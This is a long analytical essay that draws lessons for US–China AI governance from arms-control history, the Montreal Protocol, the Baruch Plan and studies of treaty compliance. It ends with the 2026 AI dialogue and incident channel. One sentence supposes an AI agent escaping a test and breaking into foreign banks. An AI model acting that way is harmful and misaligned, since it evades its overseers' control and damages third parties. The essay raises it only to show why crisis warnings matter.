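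The treaty's largest known problem is a legal exemption for gases that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% of these gases would leak, but *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 3.6%. Use of these raw materials rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Refindustry. If nothing changes, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the secret CFC-11 will delay global recovery by only 0.4 to 1.3 years. AI negotiators will face similar requests to exempt, say, medical research or the running of finished models, and they should set a date for checking whether the assumptions behind each exemption still hold.

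### Does AI development leave a trace?

CFC-11 was unusually easy to detect. It has no natural source, lasts about 50 years in the air and spreads around the world, so Korean and American scientists could measure it without China's permission. AI training releases no similar substance that other countries could measure. Satellites can sometimes detect data centres' power use and heat, but these show only that computers are running. Chip sales offer a closer parallel, because investigators could subtract the chips that countries declare from the number that factories made, much as Montzka and colleagues compared reported production with the gas in the air. But that calculation depends on company records, which a state can falsify or withhold.

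Finished models may be the nearest equivalent to CFC-11 in the atmosphere. If a country releases a model, anyone can test it and judge whether the country's declared chips could have produced it. But this requires a reliable estimate of what an honest developer could achieve with those chips, and estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency range from twofold to sixfold. After two years, the same chips could be anywhere from 4 to 36 times as productive without any cheating, so a model that seemed to need ten times the declared compute would not prove a violation. A country that cheated carefully would also keep its best model secret.

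In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. AI researchers who suddenly stop publishing or change employers might give away a covert project in the same way. But a halt in publishing would be weaker evidence now than in 1942, because leading AI companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

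Even if a forbidden training run left a trace as good as CFC-11's, the time needed to detect it and respond would be a problem. Six years of cheating delayed the ozone layer's recovery by about a year, because the damage depends on the total amount of gas released and a factory stops adding to it when it closes. A forbidden training run can finish in months, and the model remains usable after the data centre closes. Foam made with illegal CFC-11 will also keep leaking for decades, but it leaks slowly and doesn't give anyone power over other countries.

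The companies that cheated were saving money on foam, and the Chinese government could shut them down without losing anything it valued. The case is therefore encouraging for one kind of AI violation, in which a company evades rules that its own government wants to enforce. Outside evidence could help that government find the company and give officials a reason to act. If the government itself wanted the prohibited model, the Soviet biological programme would be a closer precedent. A state could even run a covert project through a nominally private company, much as the Soviet Union hid weapons work behind Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian state agency. If foreigners exposed the project, the state could close the company, blame its managers and keep a copy of the model.

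## Pooled control: the Baruch Plan and the European Coal and Steel Community

The treaties on weapons and ozone left the dangerous industry in the hands of states and their companies. After the Second World War, governments twice tried to put such an industry under a common authority. The Baruch Plan for nuclear energy failed at the United Nations and never went into operation. The European Coal and Steel Community opened in 1952 and lasted fifty years, so only it can show how pooled control works in practice. But the two rival great powers that negotiated over the Baruch Plan in 1946 faced a problem much closer to the one the United States and China would face over AI.

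### Why inspection alone would fail

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson how the world could control atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, and David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company. Their work became the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

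In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) looked first for a workable inspection system and concluded unanimously that none was possible while each country ran its own uranium plants. Peaceful and military programmes use the same mines and plants for most of the process, so inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with the material. A single enrichment plant of the type then in use would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank. Few able scientists would want the job, and those who took it would do no research of their own, so they would fall behind and might not recognise a new kind of plant. Governments would also keep suspecting one another, which would give each a reason to cheat first.

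The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, run the mines and the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on nuclear explosives. Countries could still run small research reactors and, under licence, some power stations. Inspection would be much simpler, because any uranium mine outside the Authority would be illegal whatever its owner intended.

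They were probably too pessimistic about inspection. The IAEA has checked national plants for decades, and its worst known failures involved undeclared sites, which the Authority would have had to find as well. They were also too optimistic in thinking that the Authority could "denature" fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb without a large and difficult separation effort. The boundary between the Authority's plants and everyone else's rested partly on this idea, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that such denaturing is not possible.

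The consultants expected the boundary to move, and wanted the Authority to do enough research to know when to redraw it. But if the error had emerged after countries had built licensed power stations, the Authority would have had to take over those stations, and their owners would have resisted. A body that owned only the largest AI data centres would face this problem constantly, because better algorithms keep making smaller ones dangerous.

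### Siting plants so that a seizure gives warning

The consultants accepted that United Nations guards could do little to stop a government from seizing the Authority's plants on its own soil. In a chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they proposed that the Authority spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance". If one country seized its share, everyone would know at once, and the others would have similar plants on their own territory. The consultants estimated that the aggressor would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war. The Authority would hold as little bomb-ready material as it could to keep that period long.

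This would limit the damage from a breakout without preventing it, and several AI proposals have borrowed the idea. The warning would work just as well for AI, because a host would have to expel the common body's staff, but the delay would be lost. Seized chips can run immediately, and if the building contains a finished model, the host can start using it the same day. To recreate the year's delay, the common body would need to use locks that take a long time to break and keep the most capable models somewhere else.

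The balance also depends on how evenly the body spreads its compute. If four countries each host a quarter, one that seizes its share has a third as much as the other three together. If one country hosts 70%, it can seize more than twice as much as everyone else has, and the warning does little to help them. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so they would probably have to move chips abroad or spend years building there before the system could be balanced.

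### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's reply

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch spoke to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also wanted the first step to be a survey of uranium resources, including the Soviet Union's. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, according to OSTI's *International Control*, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment.

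Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then discuss how to enforce the ban. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that six governments, including Britain and China, had already backed Baruch's plan.

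Much of the argument was about the veto, but it probably mattered less than either side claimed. Time's *Atomic Age the Inflexibles* pointed out that a country willing to commit a major violation would also be willing to refuse punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the only real sanction was the threat of war, which needed no vote. Voting rules would matter more in an AI agreement if the common body had something to withhold, such as access to chips.

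The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium and atomic plants early on, while the United States could have kept making bombs until a late stage. The US commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. The survey could also have given American bombers a list of targets, when some American generals favoured a preventive attack. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its main counterweight to the larger Soviet army in return for a promise.

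Smaller steps would have helped only a little. The United States could have handed over its bombs a few at a time and stopped if the Soviet Union cheated, but the Soviet Union could never have taken back a map of its mines. Disclosure was a risk for the Americans too, since Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might cut as much as a year from a capable rival's five-year effort. In an AI agreement, a state that declares its data centres before its rival stops training would take the same kind of risk that the Soviet Union faced.

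The commission approved the American plan on 31 December 1946, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Ten of its twelve members voted in favour, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union then blocked the plan in the Security Council. Time reported that Gromyko did not specify what controls his government would accept until June 1947, a year after Baruch's speech. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

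### Why the talks failed

Some scholars blame the Baruch Plan's terms for its failure. In a RAND study, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They warn that rivals will not see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The study is one of 43 works drawing lessons for AI from nuclear history that Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

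The terms were lopsided, but fairer ones would probably not have saved the talks. Stalin had been fully committed to building a bomb since August 1945, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Soviet records in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that he followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko was "certain" that Stalin would never have given up his bomb. The American government had also lost hope by mid-1946 and carried on mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes might have been enough to sink the plan.

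Lack of trust was one obstacle to the Baruch Plan. The American and Soviet governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the discovery of a Soviet spy ring early in 1946 added to the distrust. But more trust would not have solved the problem, because Americans would have been wrong to trust Stalin to stop his bomb programme. Zaidi and Dafoe put more weight on the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked like a mortal danger to Moscow.

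Timing seems the best single explanation, because the American monopoly made the order of steps hard to settle and gave the Soviet Union an urgent reason to build its own bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. An earlier start might also have helped, though nobody can say whether Stalin would have agreed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks before anyone had one.

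This suggests that negotiators have a better chance of agreeing on pooled control of AI while the leading countries are roughly level than after one has pulled clearly ahead. If they waited until then, they could not count on a second chance like the one that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a decisive lead in AI might never close.

### The Coal and Steel Community

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting all French and West German coal and steel production under a common High Authority. Armies depended on both industries, and Schuman said pooling them would make another war between the two countries "materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined the negotiations, and the six signed a treaty in April 1951 that took effect in July 1952. The common market for coal and iron ore opened on 10 February 1953, and the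 one for steel on 1 May.

The High Authority had nine members, who could not take instructions from any government. It could tax coal and steel companies, demand information from them, fine them and forbid cartels. A Council of six national ministers had to approve the Authority's most drastic measures. An Assembly of 78 national parliamentarians could dismiss the whole Authority by a two-thirds vote. A court heard appeals against the Authority's decisions.

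The Coal and Steel Community was much looser than the Atomic Development Authority. The mines and steelworks kept their owners, and national officials collected the fines. The treaty ran for fifty years and had no exit clause, but any government could have taken back control of its own mines in a day, and none tried. The Community is therefore weak evidence that pooling can stop a state determined to break out, but better evidence of how a common body behaves when its members' interests diverge.

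### The coal crisis of 1958 and 1959

In 1958 an economic slowdown, cheap oil and imported American coal left European mines with far more coal than they could sell. Unsold stocks at the pits roughly tripled that year, to about 25 million tonnes. Belgium, which had the most expensive mines, suffered most. The treaty allowed the High Authority to respond to such a glut by declaring a "manifest crisis" and setting production quotas for the whole Community, but only with the Council's approval.

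The High Authority asked the Council for approval to limit coal output in the spring of 1959, and the Council refused in May. France and West Germany were both opposed, and under the voting rules no proposal could pass without at least one of them. Both had their own ways to protect their mines, France through a state agency that controlled coal imports and West Germany through an import duty. Neither wanted officials in Luxembourg to decide how much its miners could dig. The High Authority fell back on smaller measures, such as aid for miners who had lost work and permission for Belgium to shut out some of its partners' coal.

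The Community survived the crisis, but national governments had managed most of it. The same emergency power worked two decades later, when the steel industry was in deep trouble. In October 1980 the Council let the European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's role, impose quotas that lasted until 1988. The treaty's text on the power had barely changed, but the largest members now wanted it used, or at least no longer blocked it.

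An AI body that needed its strongest members' consent to order a pause would be just as dependent on them, and a member close to a breakthrough would have the most reason to refuse. Negotiators could reverse the default, as they did with the snapback of sanctions on Iran, by making each permission to train large models expire unless members renew it. A blocked vote would then stop the training.

### Pooling between near-equal rivals

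Two Americans were involved in both attempts. Acheson, secretary of state by 1950, supported Schuman's proposal. John McCloy, a member of Acheson's 1946 committee, was the American High Commissioner in Germany and pressed the Ruhr's industrialists to accept the break-up of their cartels. Pooling was easier the second time partly because the United States was now protecting all six countries instead of being one of the rivals. It had troops in Germany and was allied with most of the six through NATO, founded in 1949. France could take a risk on German industry because it would not have to face Germany alone if pooling failed.

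West Germany had little to lose. It had no army, the Allies capped its steel output, and an international body already controlled how much Ruhr coal it had to export. By joining the Community, it exchanged controls imposed by the victors for ones it helped to run. France secured access to the coal its steelworks needed. Both countries gained from the start, whereas the American and Soviet plans of 1946 had each required the other side to take the first risk.

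Countries were less willing to share control when they had more to lose. Britain, which mined almost as much coal as the six members together, stayed out. In August 1954 the French parliament rejected a treaty that would have merged the six countries' armies, even though they were allies under the same protection. Governments may accept common control of an industry that matters for war but still refuse it for their defences, and the most advanced AI is likely to be both such an industry and part of those defences.

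The United States and China have no stronger state to protect them, and neither has lost a war to the other. Their nuclear weapons could partly replace the American guarantee, because each could retaliate if an agreement collapsed. The Soviet Union could not have done so in 1946. Near-equal power could also make a fair bargain easier to find. Zaidi and Dafoe include military parity among the changes that might have allowed international control to succeed. But they point out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, closely matched competitors face particular dangers. Parity would therefore help most if both governments thought the race was too dangerous to try to win.

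Researchers disagree about whether the 1946 idea suits AI. According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the idea of international control and argue that emerging technologies may demand solutions on that scale. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) is more doubtful, because atomic bombs are expensive and hard to hide while AI weapons may be neither. It also finds no political appetite even for an AI version of the IAEA. Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) considers nuclear-style control suitable for AI that is dangerous, needs substantial resources and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. The largest training runs fit that description today, but a copied model running on a few rented chips does not, so a common authority would have to keep its models from leaking as well as control its data centres.

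A pooled AI authority would also need a voting system that both the United States and China could accept. In 1946 the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, predicted that any international atomic authority would be "in reality, probably… American". The United States and its allies did hold most of the votes at the United Nations. If they had a majority in an AI authority, China would object for the same reason. If the two countries had equal votes, either could block a decision, so the authority could act only where they already agreed.

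## What studies across many treaties show

A few famous treaties can be used to support almost any conclusion about inspection, so political scientists have also compared larger numbers of treaties. Their statistical results suggest that penalties help more than monitoring alone, but very few of the treaties they compared concern security. The evidence is better on why rivals rarely agree to inspection, and the reason applies strongly to AI.

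### A review of 224 evaluations

The broadest study is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman, a scholar of global health law at York University in Canada, and colleagues. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman says the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations that measured treaties' effects statistically. The treaties dealt with the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, or trade and finance. The team converted the results to a common scale and pooled them.

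*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what their members intended. In the other five fields, it compares treaties with and without procedures for complaints, enforcement, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's bodies, was associated with better results.

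The review's finding about enforcement seems to count against an AI agreement with inspectors but no penalties, but the review can't show whether penalties make weapons treaties work better. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that only two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement mechanisms, and that none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security matters did. The finding therefore comes from comparing two environmental treaties with 31 others. Only some of the 28 were security treaties, and the review left out agreements between just two countries, such as SALT, the INF Treaty and New START.

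Another weakness is its common scale, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from random variation, so a small effect in a large data set can score higher than a large effect in a small one. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that some treaties may look ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously enough. Simmons reached a more hopeful conclusion about human rights treaties in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*. Using statistics and case studies, she found that countries that ratify them treat their people better on average. She credits this more to people inside those countries who have a stake in the rights than to pressure from other states. Such people would have trouble holding their government to an AI agreement if it broke the agreement through a secret project.

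Hoffman's team found larger effects when researchers measured from the day a government signed a treaty than when they measured from ratification, and no effect when they measured from the treaty's entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing may themselves change how governments behave. But a government may also sign when it has already decided to change course, in which case the treaty didn't cause the change.

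### Promises that are easy to keep

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) built a general argument on this problem in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, a reply to the "managerial school". These scholars had found that states mostly obey treaties without any threat of punishment. They blamed most breaches on vague rules or weak administration, and recommended advice and money over penalties.

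Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but not the recommendation. They compared states that comply with treaties to a school orchestra that has lost 75% of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than one that kept its funding. The first orchestra may be playing easier music, and states may likewise choose treaties that are easy to obey. Downs and colleagues therefore considered a treaty's "depth", or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

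In one model, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two rounds of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5%, but even permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumed payoffs. More generally, deeper promises need stronger penalties, and some promises are too deep for any penalty the parties have. For AI, an exchange of safety research would be a shallow promise, while a halt to large training runs would be a very deep one for a government that expected to win the race.

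American arms agreements before the late 1980s fit the argument fairly well. SALT II would have let the superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%. Downs and colleagues also considered the Montreal Protocol shallow, because most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before states ratified it. That judgment now looks too harsh, since members went on to phase out almost all production, but the protocol also used trade bans as enforcement.

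World trade is their best example of rules and penalties growing together. Under the old trade agreement, GATT, the losing country in a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. When members agreed on deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also agreed that a ruling would stand unless every member rejected it. The Iran deal's snapback worked on the same principle. But even automatic penalties need the cooperation of the strongest members. In December 2019 the trade appeals body ran out of judges because the United States had blocked new appointments, and a losing country could then stall a ruling by appealing.

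The theory's weakness is that judging an agreement's depth requires guessing what states would have done without it. The INF Treaty and the 1991 START treaty required large cuts but had no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they seem. They may be right, but if they can reclassify every apparently deep treaty that holds without penalties as shallow, no case could count against the theory. Their basic point still seems sound, because it requires only that the temptation to cheat influences governments. It doesn't favour a central authority, though, because they expected retaliation by individual states to be the most effective enforcement in most cases.

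### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty change behaviour?

Four countries had nuclear weapons in 1963, when President Kennedy warned that many more might soon get them. Nine have them today, although dozens could build them, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nonproliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. The treaty may have restrained its members, or it may have attracted mainly states that didn't want the bomb.

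Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to separate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from states' existing willingness to accept such commitments. They estimated that willingness from each state's record of joining other treaties, and adjusted for it when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but it can't rule out every hidden difference. For example, a government that has privately lost interest in the bomb may have the same treaty record as one that still wants it.

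Scholars had already argued about sorting in studies of International Monetary Fund rules. Jana von Stein found that much of the apparent effect of joining came from which states chose to join. In reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that this bias is real but argues that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably did both, though it screened imperfectly, since Iraq and North Korea joined and pursued weapons anyway.

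Even a treaty that only separated states that would comply anyway from those that wouldn't would be useful, because members would know to watch the states that refused to join. But this works only if a state that plans to cheat has much to lose by joining. Such a state would lose almost nothing by signing an AI pledge that has no inspections.

### The security cost of inspection

Coe and Vaynman think fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why rivals reject arms control, because a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. They built a model to explain why states usually don't allow this.

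In the model, one state can arm and another can monitor it. The first decides in each period whether to invest in a weapons project that may succeed. The second can offer concessions in return for restraint, or respond with war or a build-up of its own. Leaving aside the lower value of future benefits, restraint pays if:

*chance of losing the deal × value of the deal ≥ chance of success × gain from success − cost of trying*

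A state that cheats loses the deal if its project succeeds, because it then reveals its new power to demand more. It also loses the deal if the project fails and monitors detect it. Suppose a project costs 1 unit, has a 10% chance of success per period and would gain the state 50. The expected profit is 4. If the deal is worth 10, deterring the state takes at least a 40% chance of losing it, so monitors have to detect a third of failed attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, they have to detect seven-eighths. A state that is likely to succeed quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

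Coe and Vaynman set two requirements for an agreement. Inspectors must see enough to deter cheating (transparency), but they must not learn so much that their government would rather attack or race than keep the deal (security). If deterring cheating takes more access than the host can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

If access did not harm the host's security, states in the model could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was, because the host would allow more access. That result may not apply fully to AI, because it assumes that a state that immediately detects cheating is no worse off than it would have been without a deal. A country that had paused its own research and lost its best teams would need time to restart, so it would be worse off.

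Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. It resisted most at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden weapons work but also protected Saddam. The United States was then helping opponents who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Inspectors could face the same ambiguity at a data centre, where a government might refuse entry to hide a forbidden training run or to protect a legal intelligence system.

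Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of land and air forces partly because inspectors would have seen how few military supplies it had. France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it. The naval treaties avoided this problem because foreigners could count battleships without inspections.

In the INF talks, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive plants. American officials later proposed closely monitoring a single missile factory, with a sensor that would identify banned missiles without revealing the design of others. Soviet leaders decided that their generals' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence. The security risk of inspection therefore depends partly on how negotiators design it and on what leaders think they have to hide.

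The three cases involve arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But three cases are a small sample of negotiations, and Coe and Vaynman chose which ones to study. Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for better relations could also explain much of the INF agreement. The evidence from Iraq is more convincing, because recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

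Neutral inspectors could make inspections less of a security risk if both sides trusted them, but the CIA's infiltration of weapons inspections in Iraq gives states a reason to distrust them. Better sensors could reduce the need for access, although *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage. Engineers are working on ways to limit what AI inspectors learn.

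### Where AI falls

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies are hardest to inspect. It classifies 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and industry use them. Inspectors of a widely used technology are more likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
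| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several treaties | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: treaties with limited inspection or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970: almost no treaties |

A technology can move between these groups. In 1964, talks on freezing missile numbers failed partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in silos and looked quite different from space rockets, which made SALT easier to verify. Satellites became harder to classify over the same period, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

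Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of many uses and poor visibility a "dead zone". The only treaty they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. They place AI there too, because military and civilian systems look alike and AI will spread through both armies and economies. They consider the obstacles to controlling military AI insurmountable and suggest that states regulate behaviour instead. But other states could then respond only after the harm was done, which may be too late in a breakout.

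Their verdict is too pessimistic for an agreement on compute. The dead zone contains only five of their technologies, and they scored each one only as high or low. They also excluded components such as microprocessors, which a compute agreement would control. And if an agreement banned all training runs above a certain size, inspectors would not have to tell military runs from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, a ban on making any motor vehicles, which would have been easier to verify but might have harmed the civilian economy too much. A limit on only the largest training runs would do less harm, though inspectors would still have to distinguish training from ordinary use.

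A compute limit would not solve the problem of AI's many uses, because one data centre may serve hospitals, banks and an intelligence agency. States could reduce it by moving the largest training runs to separate sites. AI training would then be more like nuclear technology, whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart from outside but which is isolated enough for governments to accept inspectors.

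### Why the record flatters tight regimes

None of these studies directly compares tight and loose regimes, and very few tight ones have existed. The clearest example, the Coal and Steel Community, had six members, all under American protection. The Baruch Plan would have been a much harder test, but it never went into operation, so statistics on how treaties perform can't include it. The tight regimes that exist were easier to agree on than one between rivals would be, so their record makes tight control look more reliable than it is.

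If Downs and colleagues are right that states insist on strong enforcement where they most expect cheating, there is also an opposite bias, which makes strict agreements look worse than they are. For AI, the first bias probably matters more, because rivals usually reach no inspection agreement at all when inspections would seriously endanger their security. The record of loose regimes also looks better than it should, because many of them asked states to give up very little.

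Hostility alone does not rule out a tight agreement between the United States and China. An analysis of a broad range of cases in War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible even in tense periods. But the two countries would have to give up control of a technology that both expect to need for their economies and their defence, and no pair of rivals has yet done that voluntarily.

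## Loose arrangements today: the US–China dialogue and deterrence by sabotage

As of December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has accepted any limit on what it builds. Some strategists think the two countries also tacitly restrain each other, because each could sabotage an AI project that threatened its survival. Both arrangements are loose, since neither country gives up control of its AI programme or lets inspectors in.

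### A dialogue that started twice

American and Chinese leaders first recognised the need for formal AI talks in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. The best known came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the Geneva meeting stalled and advise both governments to send technical experts alongside senior officials.

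The talks began again under President Trump. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue under the trade consultations. The ministry's spokesman said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Both men also run the trade negotiations, so a quarrel over tariffs could easily interrupt the AI talks.

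Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue a few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists it seventh of eight results. The text describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with another exchange in November and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

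The American text is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its sentences on AI, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), are almost the same as those in the Chinese text. But the White House also reported that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. This difference hardly matters, but the two governments may also disagree about what they promised on more important points, and they have no joint body to settle such disagreements.

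### A channel for undefined incidents

Neither government has publicly explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody knows what kind of notice each side would give the other. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

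The channel could still be valuable. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and started breaking into Chinese banks, Chinese officials might take this for a deliberate attack, and a prompt warning from Washington could stop them from retaliating. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same warning, so Chinese officials would have to check the American account or rely on a record of honest warnings.

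A crisis call also works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China had declined a call between the two defence ministers. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two armed forces agreed in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. The memorandum might make such a refusal less likely.

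The agreement includes no limits on training or chips, no inspections and no penalties. American officials want to keep it that way. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

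Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that binding rules are politically unworkable for both countries at present. The United States has no reason to restrict its own companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept outsiders examining its model weights and training. China's objection may be a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because inspectors could count chips without seeing any weights. Chatham House expects durable rules only after a crisis makes inaction worse than coordination. Nuclear safeguards improved after the discoveries in Iraq, but that took six years.

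MacCarthy and Schonander think the dialogue should stay modest. They want the two countries to exchange technical advice on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI systems, and to keep export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. This is a sensible way to start, because both countries can benefit without giving up anything they need to compete. For the same reason, success on these subjects would be weak evidence that the two could agree to slow down.

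### The November meetings

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. He also said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced a further agreement, this one on military AI, in a television interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

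Bessent described this agreement in several ways that differ in meaning. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Taken literally, this would rule out the guns on many warships that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. He then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human involved. Those versions would allow such guns, but they would also allow much else, such as an officer approving a computer's list of 200 targets in ten minutes, which involves a human but gives them little control over the decision.

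The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure it "always remains under human control". Xinhua did not mention military decisions or any agreement about them. The only evidence for the pledge is therefore Bessent's statement, whereas both governments had reported the narrower nuclear statement of 2024. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Outsiders could hardly check it, because the only record of who approved a strike would normally be in the attacker's own systems.

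Neither government appears to have reported a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have been the promised exchange, or the session may have been delayed. By early December, the two governments had not published any shared testing practices or rules for the incident channel.

### New chip controls in the same week

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions extend to data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been renting chips they could not import. Bessent said afterwards that this remote access had been "curtailed", according to AsiaOne. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

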